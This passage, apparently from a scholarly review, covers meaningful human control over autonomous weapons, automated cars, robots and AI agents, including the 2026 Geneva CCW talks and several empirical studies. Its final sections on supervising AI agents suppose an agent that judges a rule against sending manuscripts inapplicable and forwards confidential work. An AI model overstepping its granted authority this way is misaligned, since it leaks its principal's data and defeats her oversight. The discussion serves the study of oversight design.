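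| 5 | Sets the mission and takes no further part | Only within very tight limits of space and time |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default unless states agree on an exception, which would specify what control is enough for a given weapon and use. Weapons that can search for a long time, learn or act in a swarm are harder to predict, which counts in favour of a higher level of human control.

In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" that an operator has marked out and attacks what it finds there. The missile cannot circle and wait, so the operator has to be convinced that the box contains valid targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard this as a borderline case that should not be an exception, because the missile makes the final selection. They point out that the Royal Air Force judged an earlier version, which could work only in this mode, incompatible with its rules of engagement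 in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target by laser.

An inspector could apply this scheme more easily than the tracking condition, because she can check whether an operator has a working veto. But the veto may give the operator little control. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that automation bias gets worse when people can only override decisions a machine has already made, and that faster weapons could make supervision a formality. They therefore ask for interfaces that explain why the weapon proposes a target, and for training in its known weaknesses. At level 3, an operator who approves forty targets an hour has 90 seconds for each, and explanations probably wouldn't make up for the lack of time.

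Steven Umbrello tries to combine the operational and design approaches. He uses the kind of planning and targeting process that Ekelhof describes at the operational level, and tracking and tracing at the design level. He argues that a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself could be under meaningful human control if people exercise control at both levels, so he would accept some weapons that Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude.

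Combining the two levels has a clear advantage because each can catch mistakes that the other would miss. A targeting officer is unlikely to find a fault in the software, and an engineer cannot know that a village market opens at nine. Neither level helps much with an event after launch that nobody at either level expected. A weapon needs tight limits or someone who can still intervene to handle such events. This makes Umbrello's proposal closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's than it first appears.

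### The Geneva talks in 2026

Governments have argued about the same question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafted elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair asked delegations in 2025 whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

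That December's draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They were to limit its targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning as it operated. They also had to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it would destroy or neutralise itself. The "and/or" would have allowed a weapon that nobody could recall. None of these measures required a person to approve each attack.

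At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegations disagreed about how direct control had to be, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said that this law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Canada thought that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack.

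Singapore objected to a proposed requirement that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It cited air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement merely remote or procedural. Both worries are reasonable, but a single phrase is unlikely to address both if it must cover air defence as well as a weapon that searches a town for people to attack.

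Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control" because the latter could suggest ongoing human control during operation. In a statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. Israel's preferred word order prevailed. According to a further United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record shortly before adoption that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of use.

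The chair also recorded an understanding that bears on what counts as a human decision. He distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have identified, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon determines what to attack. Only a weapon used against a class falls within the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. On this reading, the missile sent against one column of tanks seems to fall outside the definition, while a Harpy looking for any enemy radar falls inside it.

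The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the requirement of human control and judgement but criticises late changes, which it blames on Russia, the United States and others. These changes removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria called the result well below its expectations, and Russia said that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control.

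In November the parties had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. On 21 November the conference agreed to develop an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so it may or may not become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

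### What kind of control the texts require

The Geneva texts mostly adopt a system-level notion of control. They allow people to exercise control through planning, limits on use and the chain of command, and set no general requirement that an operator approve each attack. Asaro and O'Connell would find this inadequate, while Roorda could accept much of it.

It is still narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's notion, in which designers have a central part because commanders can rely only on a weapon whose makers have made its behaviour predictable and explained its limits. The September text kept measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, as the chair told the preparatory meeting, but the cuts removed several of the properties that commanders need. A duty to anticipate a weapon's effects is hard to fulfil if the weapon is unpredictable. The December draft also included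 provisions for states to train commanders and operators and to ensure individual accountability. These resemble the tracing condition, although they did not require the same person to understand the weapon and answer for it.

The ICRC holds that people need not control an autonomous weapon while it operates, but they must control what it does in each specific attack, so general confidence in a well-designed weapon is not enough. In its working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house that soldiers are firing from would not qualify, because it is a military objective only while they are using it that way. The restriction would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose status is less likely to change between launch and impact.

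American policy is system-level too. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the armed forces may use them, and the directive sets requirements for testing and training. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

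In Geneva, the United States favoured national guidelines over binding international rules and sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. National reviewers can examine a weapon thoroughly, including details that no state would show to an international body. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing about an earlier version of the directive, noted that senior officials could authorise exceptions to its restrictions. The same weapon might therefore fail a review one year and pass it the next because the policy had changed, and another country might apply different criteria.

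## Design requirements and attempts to measure meaningful human control

The tracking and tracing conditions are too general for an official to check when reviewing a weapon or a car. An engineer cannot learn from them whose reasons matter in a given situation, or how to establish that somebody understands the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, took the two conditions as given, asked which design measures would satisfy them, and grouped their answers into four properties that a system should have.

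They illustrate the properties with two imaginary systems. One is a car that can drive a whole trip by itself, although its driver must supervise constantly. The other is a hiring program that scores recorded video interviews. It infers traits such as creativity from candidates' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. It learned to do this from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation of them.

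### Four properties

Engineers already specify the conditions an automated car is designed for, such as types of road and weather, and call these its operational design domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea to a *moral operational design domain*, the set of situations, described in moral as well as technical terms, in which a system may operate. Everyone knows that it is normally acceptable to use a hammer to drive in a nail but not to injure a person, but somebody has to spell out what is acceptable for a hiring program. The employer may want to reduce discrimination, while candidates may want a say in how they present themselves, and these aims can conflict.

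The designers then have to keep the system inside its domain. Some technical limits are easy to enforce. A digital fence can confine a vehicle to an area, and many aircraft ignore pilot commands that would take them beyond safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce because they are hard to measure and people disagree about them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not the software, to decide when a system may leave its domain. People may also decide that a task is unsuitable for AI, so the design process can take account of objections such as the view that machines should not judge job candidates.

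A system that stays inside its moral operational design domain is more likely to respond to the relevant reasons, as the tracking condition requires. Writing the domain down also helps meet the tracing condition, because developers and users can then see what they will have to answer for.

Another property, *shared representations*, mainly serves tracking. People and software need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. For example, nobody may be steering a car if the driver believes the car is doing it while the software represents her as doing it. Designers also have to decide how detailed the software's representation should be. To deal with a pedestrian, a car may need only her position and path, or it may also need her height and age, perhaps because children are more likely to run into the road. In hiring, the employer, the candidates and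 the program need a common understanding of competence. A program trained on performance reviews may have learned what managers like, which could differ from competence.

Requiring every machine to have shared representations seems too strict. A timer that disarms a weapon when a ceasefire begins can track the commander's reasons without representing her, the enemy or the ceasefire. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask only for "appropriate" representations, so they could say that a timer needs to represent only the time. Shared representations are most useful for software that has to predict what people will do.

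The next requirement is that *ability and authority match responsibility*. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver may have the authority to take the wheel, but that helps little if the car warns her one second before a collision. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that second. A manager may have the final say on whom to hire but approve a program's list of candidates without assessing any of them.

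This property helps with tracing by adding the power to prevent harm, which the original condition did not mention. It also helps with tracking, because someone who can intervene can make the system respond to reasons that the software has missed. A designer who finds a mismatch can warn the driver earlier, train her better or give some of her responsibility to somebody else. The designer also has to check again later, because a driver who could handle the car in her first week might not be able to in her tenth. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention, for example, that people may start speeding when a car helps them steer.

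Finally, the system's actions must have *explicit links to people who are aware of their responsibility*. A person who makes a morally important decision about the system must know at the time that she is responsible for it. Investigators must also be able to readily trace an outcome to the decisions that led to it. If the hiring program rejects a good candidate, the records should show who set the pass mark and who chose performance reviews as training data.

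This property supports tracing, but it is stricter than the condition set by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who required one informed person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the same understanding from everyone who makes morally important decisions about the system's design, deployment or use, and a log of those decisions. Even a complete log may not show what went wrong, because many devices and programs can interact in ways that no single decision explains.

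Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each of the four properties necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. But having all four may not be enough. The properties also come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the case. Designers can therefore use them to identify what a system lacks, but they don't give a licensing authority a threshold for approval.

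### Keeping control as the system changes

Machines, users and rules all change after a system goes into service, so designers also need to know who can correct it and how. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes a framework intended for any autonomous system. Calvert reviewed research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and related ideas such as "contestable AI", which people can challenge throughout its life.

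From this he derived nine principles. Two of them are the tracking and tracing conditions themselves. The others tell designers to:

- distinguish people close to the machine's operation from people further away;
- treat the machine and everything around it as one connected system;
- use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them;
- keep improving the machine and the people who control it;
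- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how people and machines share control;
- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not cause a catastrophe.

Calvert notes that redundancy was not previously part of the theory. Adding it makes sense if control is meant to keep risks acceptable, because even a person who understands a system perfectly may be unable to stop it if its only brake fails.

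The framework maps who can influence what. The machine, its user and possibly a remote supervisor are at the centre. Designers, manufacturers, trainers and the physical surroundings come next, and governments, regulators and society are furthest out. People further from the centre can deliberately change the system through a software update, a training course or a new rule. Calvert calls this explicit distal updating. In implicit proximal updating, the user or the machine learns from experience. Accidents can also cause public pressure that leads to new rules, so influence runs outwards from the machine as well as towards it.

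To apply the framework, a design team first identifies the parts of its system. It then works out who can control the machine directly, who can influence it from a distance, how a chain of control connects these people to the machine, and where human reasons enter the design. Calvert sketches this for a program that diagnoses patients. A physician would approve each diagnosis before treatment, the program would alert her when its confidence was low, and the hospital would specify in advance whether she, the hospital or the supplier had final responsibility. Doctors, regulators and patient groups would help refine the arrangement.

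Calvert acknowledges that the map is more useful for tracing than for tracking. It can show that a regulator influences a manufacturer, but not whether the manufacturer's cars slow down where the regulator wants them to. Finding that out still requires defining the regulator's reasons and testing the cars.

Calvert also seems too optimistic about learning. He treats experience as improving control, and it often does. But a driver whose car has worked well for a year may stop watching the road, and a machine that keeps learning may drift from the reasons it was built to follow.

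### Felt control and effective control

Most attempts to test these ideas have asked drivers about their experience. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' reports with what they did in a simulator. The participants were 24 students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants could not brake or accelerate. On about 1.4 km of country road, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles by swerving into the opposite lane, which had five oncoming vehicles.

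The study compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, so the driver could feel the automation's pull and correct it continuously. In traded control, only one of them steered at a time. If the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, the automation disengaged completely. It gradually resumed steering once the driver had relaxed her grip for more than a second.

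Participants first drove one trial by hand and then eight with automation, four in each mode, in random order. In every automated trial, the car behaved as if it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered, without warning, towards a collision that only the driver could prevent. The researchers had told participants that the automation might cause collisions and that they should intervene when it behaved unsafely. They also varied the motorcyclist's position so that participants could not learn where the failure would happen.

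After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions, and that they felt responsible. Five statements came from the properties Cavalcante Siebert's group had proposed, and two were about safety and trust. None covered the moral operational design domain, which was the same in both modes.

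George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes and found four of them. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, used less peak force, kept a larger time margin before a collision and intervened more often. The differences in reaction time and interventions are hard to interpret because the study measured these differently in the two modes. In shared control, an intervention began when the driver noticeably pushed against the automation, whereas in traded control the driver had to make it disengage.

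The researchers also predicted fifteen links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but the data confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (β = −0.34, p = 0.001, where β is the slope in the statistical model).

George and colleagues also expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a *stronger* sense of sufficient control (β = 0.24, p = 0.01). This could easily be a chance result, since an occasional false positive is to be expected in fifteen tests. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. The link between steering conflict and feeling understood meets that threshold, but the link with reaction time does not.

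If the effect is real, complacency may explain it, because people who feel in control may pay less attention. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers using shared control reacted faster and rated their control higher. However, their model accounts for steering mode, so the link concerns differences within each mode. Shared control could make everyone faster even if the drivers who feel most in control react more slowly than others using the same mode.

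George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like one's own doing. Some drivers may also have seen the danger early and waited because they were confident they could avoid it, in which case their slow reactions would be a sign of good control. The study did not measure what drivers had noticed, so it cannot separate these explanations.

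Under two of the three explanations, a driver can feel more in control even though her actual control has stayed the same or worsened. George and colleagues warn that feeling in control does not show that a person could have influenced the outcome. An inspector who wants to know whether drivers can prevent collisions should therefore count the collisions they prevent.

A driver's feeling that the car understands them is also weak evidence of tracking. The automation in the simulator followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, regardless of who was driving or what they wanted. When participants felt understood, the car had only pushed in a direction that suited them. George and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer might create this impression through careful tuning, without making the car adapt to anyone.

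This conclusion counts against their own proposal that manufacturers could submit results from such experiments when applying for approval of a new car. If ratings counted towards approval, a manufacturer could improve them by making the steering wheel softer. The car would then feel more cooperative but respond no better to the driver's reasons. An approval authority should give more weight to whether drivers avoided the motorcyclist.

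Participants gave fairly high ratings for responsibility in both modes. Being told by the researchers that they were responsible was apparently enough. The ratings are encouraging for tracing, but people can also accept responsibility for things they cannot prevent. George and colleagues cite other research that found people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Some participants felt less responsible at times. One mentioned being forced into certain moves under shared control, and another being physically disengaged under traded control.

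The study cannot show how drivers in general behave. The participants were few, young and similar to one another, and many had little experience of automated cars. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, so some participants may have taken risks they would avoid on a road. George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of both steering modes, without the warning sounds a real car might have. They present the results as preliminary evidence that their method is useful.

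### Interviews with Tesla users

Interviews with people who use automation every day avoid some of these problems, but they don't measure driving. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed interviews with 103 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, and 99 of the interviews were usable. Despite its name, the software was a level 2 system, so the driver had to supervise it.

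A program searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task, such as braking, within about 20 words of a term related to safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. The counts below are totals across the four driving tasks they studied.

| What the driver felt | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
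| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In every passage where drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to track their reasons. But drivers also felt safe in 13 passages that described such a failure. Some felt safe because they could take over immediately. One driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others trusted the car's judgement more than their own.

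The method partly guarantees the strong connection in the table. Suryana and colleagues used the same passages to determine both what drivers felt and whether the car had tracked their reasons. A driver who says she felt unsafe because the car braked for no reason answers both questions at once. To test the connection properly, researchers would need separate evidence of what the car did, such as its recorded data, as Suryana and colleagues recommend.

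Suryana and colleagues also judge whether the car tracked a reason in a way that differs from Veluwenkamp's reading of the tracking condition. One driver said the car often moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure to track her reasons, presumably because the car did not do what she expected. But if she wanted to arrive sooner, the car served that reason better than she would have. The study measures how well the car met drivers' expectations, which are often a good guide to their reasons but can be wrong.

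The 13 passages raise a different concern, since drivers who feel safe because they can take over are relying on their own supervision, and Bainbridge's work suggests that people supervise reliable machines badly. The interviews cannot show whether these drivers would have reacted in time. The participants had volunteered to test the software and responded to a request on social media, so they may have been more enthusiastic and attentive than ordinary drivers.

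### Crashes and missed decisions

Researchers who study crashes are less likely to confuse feelings with control, since they start from a case in which something went wrong. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) reviewed documented accidents involving partly automated vehicles. They found a mismatch between people's responsibility and their ability to fulfil the role assigned to them. The property of matched ability and authority is supposed to prevent this mismatch.

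According to *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, an investigator who looks only at operational control will miss this mismatch, because the steering wheel and brakes may have worked perfectly and the driver may have been free to use them at any time. It appears only when the investigator asks whether a person in that position could realistically have noticed the danger and acted. The paper therefore recommends that developers and approval authorities consider meaningful human control before vehicles reach the road.

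A crash investigation can also trace responsibility beyond the driver, as the one into the 2018 accident in Tempe did. But it comes too late to protect the people hurt in that crash, and crashes are a biased sample. An investigator who studies only crashes sees where control failed, but cannot know how often drivers in the same position prevented a crash. If 99 out of 100 drivers facing the same failure braked in time, the one crash would make the task look harder than it was.

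Tests with robots could count both failures and successes before anyone gets hurt. Today's firefighting robots mostly operate by remote control. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) imagine a more autonomous robot that explores burning buildings. It makes routine decisions itself and gives a human operator the morally sensitive ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to save a victim. The operator can also take back any decision that the robot has wrongly treated as routine.

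Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group with five experts, rather than testing operators, to work out how to measure control in such a team. The experts thought it useful to quantify the tracing condition, and suggested measuring how well operators understand the situation and how well they perform. They also thought that good outcomes were not enough, because the level of control depends on the reasons behind them. For example, a robot might rescue everyone by luck while its operator did not understand what it was doing. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose simulations that record people's responses, followed by interviews about why events happened as they did.

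They also suggest a way of scoring the operator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot faces 100 decisions, 20 of them morally sensitive. It recognises 15 of these and hands them to the operator, but treats the other five as routine. She notices three of the five and takes them back (hits), but lets the other two through (misses). She also takes back eight of the 80 routine decisions (false alarms).

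Verhagen and colleagues suggest that hits and misses matter most and that false alarms are less of a problem. But an operator who took back every decision would have no misses, and she would lose the benefit of an autonomous robot. The false alarm rate is needed to show whether she can tell sensitive decisions from routine ones. In the example, the operator took back 60% of the sensitive decisions that the robot had kept and only 10% of the routine ones, so she was not just guessing.

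This score measures effective control much more directly than a questionnaire does, but it still depends on someone deciding in advance which decisions are morally sensitive. Verhagen and colleagues mention questionnaires and crowdsourcing as ways to identify warning signs, such as the number of victims or the risk that the building will collapse. If the people who choose these signs omit, for example, a neighbouring care home, neither the robot nor the test will account for it, and the operator's score will look better than it should.

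### Measuring a whole system

All of these methods except crash analysis focus on the person nearest to the machine, understandably, since drivers and operators are easy to recruit and their tasks last minutes. But a study can find that drivers feel in control, or even react well, and still leave most of the whole-system account untested. George and colleagues accept this limit and recommend that later experiments include designers, regulators and other road users.

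A system-level measurement would need different tests for different parts. For a fleet of partly automated cars, it might include these:

| Part of the system | What to find out | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Can they act in the time available? | Simulate rare failures and count how many they catch |
| Cars | Do they respond when a relevant reason changes? | Change one reason at a time, such as a speed limit |
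| Engineers and managers | Does anyone understand the cars and expect to answer for them? | Ask them to predict what a car will do in new situations, then run the tests |
| Roads and maps | Are they in the state that the design relies on? | Inspect lane markings and compare maps with streets |
| Regulators | Can they get a fault corrected? | Measure the time from the first report until every car is safe |

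Tests of automated cars should cover distant reasons, such as a city's decision to close a street outside a school, as well as near ones, such as a driver's decision to turn. A driver who turns the wheel finds out within a second whether the car responds. The city's new rule may take days to reach every car, and may never reach cars whose owners don't install updates. An inspector could measure this delay. A car that gets the rule a month late responds badly to the city's reasons, even if it responds to its driver instantly.

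An inspector interviewing engineers would have to do more than ask whether they feel responsible. The inspector could pick an unusual event from the fleet's records and ask the company to find the decisions behind it. The links that Cavalcante Siebert's group asks for exist if this takes an afternoon and the people who made the decisions can explain them, but not if the company can only name someone who never knew she was in charge. The inspector should also check whether anyone who foresees a danger has the authority to delay a release.

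Calvert describes an earlier model for automated driving that combines the results for the tracing condition into one score, based on how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Such a score at least covers more people than the driver. But an average could hide a critical weakness, because excellent engineers do not make up for a driver who has half a second to react to a danger that only she can see.

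Requiring a minimum score for everyone would also be a mistake, because one part of the system can sometimes do the work of another. Where a wall separates automated vehicles from all other traffic and no vehicle needs a driver, it does not matter that nobody on board can steer. A better approach would be to check, for each situation in the moral operational design domain, whether *some* part of the system responds in time.

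Even then, an inspector cannot add up the results for separate parts. Suppose drivers would catch 60 of 100 dangerous failures and the emergency brake would deal with 50 of them. If the two are independent, 20 failures would get past both. But fog may blind the driver and the brake's camera at the same time, and in the worst case 40 would get through. The inspector therefore has to test drivers and brakes together, in the conditions hardest for both.

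Someone also has to decide how many undetected failures are acceptable, and no measurement can settle this. The decision depends on how serious the harm would be, who would suffer it and what the alternative is. A company deciding alone would have an interest in setting a high limit. Pedestrians, who bear much of the risk, should have some say, perhaps through the regulator.

A measure of control also needs to be tested. The simulator and interview studies did not examine whether cars with higher ratings have fewer crashes, or whether their manufacturers are better at explaining crashes. A regulator that oversees several fleets could compare each fleet's score with its later record. If high-scoring fleets were no safer and their companies were no better at saying who had decided what, the regulator should change the measure before relying on it to approve another car.

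## AI agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning and using tools, for example to search files, run code or send messages. Most of its actions are too small to matter much by themselves. Its supervisor may have thousands of trivial decisions to consider, rather than the one momentous decision that the supervisor of a missile has. She may object to their combined effect even if she has no objection to any single one.

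Baum and colleagues develop this point with their example of the head of a research group who leaves her correspondence to an agent. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It runs continuously and handles dozens of items an hour.

### Approving every action or reviewing totals

Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours a day. If the head of the group took one minute to approve each of the 320 items, she would spend more than five hours a day on approvals, and the agent would save her very little time. She could approve them faster, but then she would be like the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

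She could instead check weekly totals. This takes only minutes, but she can't tell from a total such as "15 meetings declined" whether the agent declined the right ones, and by then any harm has already happened. Mistakes can also grow during the week. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that agents act fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can cascade through a workflow.

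Many users stop approving each action, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use its own products. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

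Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. This is plausible, though the interruption rate does not show that they stopped the agent at the right moments. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also sells these agents and used its own model to classify what they did.

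Anthropic's figures on risk are mostly reassuring. Of nearly a million actions sampled from other companies' use of its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so an agent that answers someone's correspondence routinely takes actions of this kind.

### The normative agenda

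Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise much of their control before the agent starts. The person who delegates, the principal, writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the conditions under which the agent is to act, and she revises it as she learns how the agent behaves. The agenda is meant to make her distal reasons explicit, such as her plans, her values and the duties of her job.

The proposal builds on Thomas Sheridan's work on automation. Sheridan divided a supervisor's job into planning a task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the computer, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. A fast agent makes monitoring the hardest of these, so Baum and colleagues shift the effort to planning, teaching and learning. They keep intervention, but the agenda determines in advance when the agent must request it.

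An agenda has four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, they might look like this:

- **Purposes** are what the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first when two conflict. The agent should protect the principal's research time, but a student's deadline has priority.
- **Limits of authority** determine which actions, tools, data and people are in scope. The agent may decline meetings but may not send out unpublished manuscripts.
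- **Considerations** are the values and norms that the agent should weigh when no rule settles the case. For example, supervising students matters more than publicity.
- **Triggers for calling a human** are the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. It might have to ask before declining the same student twice, or whenever a request is unlike any it has dealt with before.

A manager who delegates to a human secretary can leave much of this unsaid. The secretary picks up the customs of the office, and the manager can ask whether the secretary understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think that an agent has no such background and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. This may be too pessimistic about background knowledge, since a language model has probably learned from its training data that professors are supposed to see their students. But it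 can't have learned from that data how this particular professor prioritizes between her students and her funder's deadlines.

The agenda has to contain reasons as well as rules, because rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. The principal may allow her agent to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but that permission does not apply to a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. An agent given only the rule will turn him away, whereas one also told that the rule is meant to protect her from strangers may recognise the exception.

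However, an agent that can recognise exceptions may also find some that its principal would reject. It might decide that a manuscript is harmless and that the rule against sending it does not apply. The limits of authority are therefore safer if they don't depend on the agent's judgement. Baum and colleagues distinguish training the agent to follow the agenda from containing it, which means restricting what it can do regardless of what it concludes. An agent without access to the folder of manuscripts cannot forward them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly lists minimising agents' privileges by means outside the language model as one of the challenges they pose.

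### A week of declined meetings

Suppose the secretary agent receives 50 meeting requests in its first week, 10 of them from students. It declines 15, and each refusal has a good explanation: the slot was taken, the topic was minor or the request came too late.

| Requests from | Received | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |

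Students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so a policy that looks neutral turns most students away. The principal regards supervision as one of her main duties and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she could not have detected it by checking any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues want her to find it by repeating three phases. She specifies the agenda, the agent operates under it, and she then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In this case, she discovers a commitment that she never wrote down because it was so obvious to her. She may also find cases in which the agent had to choose between considerations she had not ranked. The inspection also gives the students a chance to object, and the next version of the agenda might reserve two afternoons for them.

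The eight students still lost their meetings in the first week. An agenda prevents only the harms its author thought of. The cycle reveals other harms only after they happen, as a review of totals does. Inspection is more useful than a total because the principal compares the whole pattern with her commitments and changes what the agent will do next.

How much this matters depends on whether she can repair the damage. She can see the students the following week. In another version of the example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen colleagues, each with a good reason to ask for it, until confidential work is circulating widely and nobody can take it back. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated cases first, and inspecting at several intervals, from a pause within a session to a review after many weeks. It would also make sense to give a new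 agent very little authority and extend it only after a few uneventful inspections.

A similar pattern can arise when many machines act at once. Longo describes drone swarms for disaster response in which each drone follows fairly simple local rules while an operator watches a combined picture. He warns that responders may help only the people the system detects and overlook needs it cannot easily measure. Even if every drone searched sensibly, the swarm might miss people trapped indoors, and an operator who could redirect any drone at any moment might not notice.

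### Three demands on the technology

An agenda is useful only if it can be implemented in the technology. Baum and colleagues make three demands of the agent together with the software and organisation that contain it.

*Articulability* means that the principal can express her reasons in a form that preserves their structure, including which ones can override others and when. Neither a closed list of rules nor a single score for the agent to maximise meets this requirement, even if the agent happens to behave well. Language models accept instructions in ordinary sentences, but an instruction contributes to control only if it influences what the agent does.

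*Inspectability* means that people can compare what the agent did with the agenda. The system must record enough to show how each action relates to the principal's reasons, and combine many records so that she can see a pattern. The result must also be short enough to read. Baum and colleagues say that a million correct justifications in a form no human can read would fail.

*Modifiability* means that a revision reaches the agent reliably and in time. The principal should be able to change one consideration without anyone retraining the whole model. If she puts students first on Friday and the agent still uses the old agenda on Wednesday, she will learn little from her next inspection about whether the change worked.

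Even a system that meets all three demands might ignore the agenda's contents, so Baum and colleagues also require tracking, which means that the agent's behaviour has to change when the agenda changes. In the secretary example, the principal could test this by revising the agenda and then running the previous week's 50 requests through the agent again in a simulation. If it still declined eight of the ten students, the revision would not have given her any control.

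### Answering without being at fault

Now suppose the agenda was sound and the principal inspected the agent's work carefully, but a confidential draft leaked in a way nobody could have foreseen. She is not at fault, and on many theories of responsibility nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that she still has to answer for the leak. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea from earlier work by Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors.

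Being answerable means owing other people an explanation. An answerable person is not necessarily blameworthy, because a good explanation can show that blame is unwarranted. The principal may *justify* what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, as she might if the agent had declined students only when a more urgent commitment required it. She may instead *excuse* it by admitting that something went wrong and explaining why it would be unfair to blame her. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

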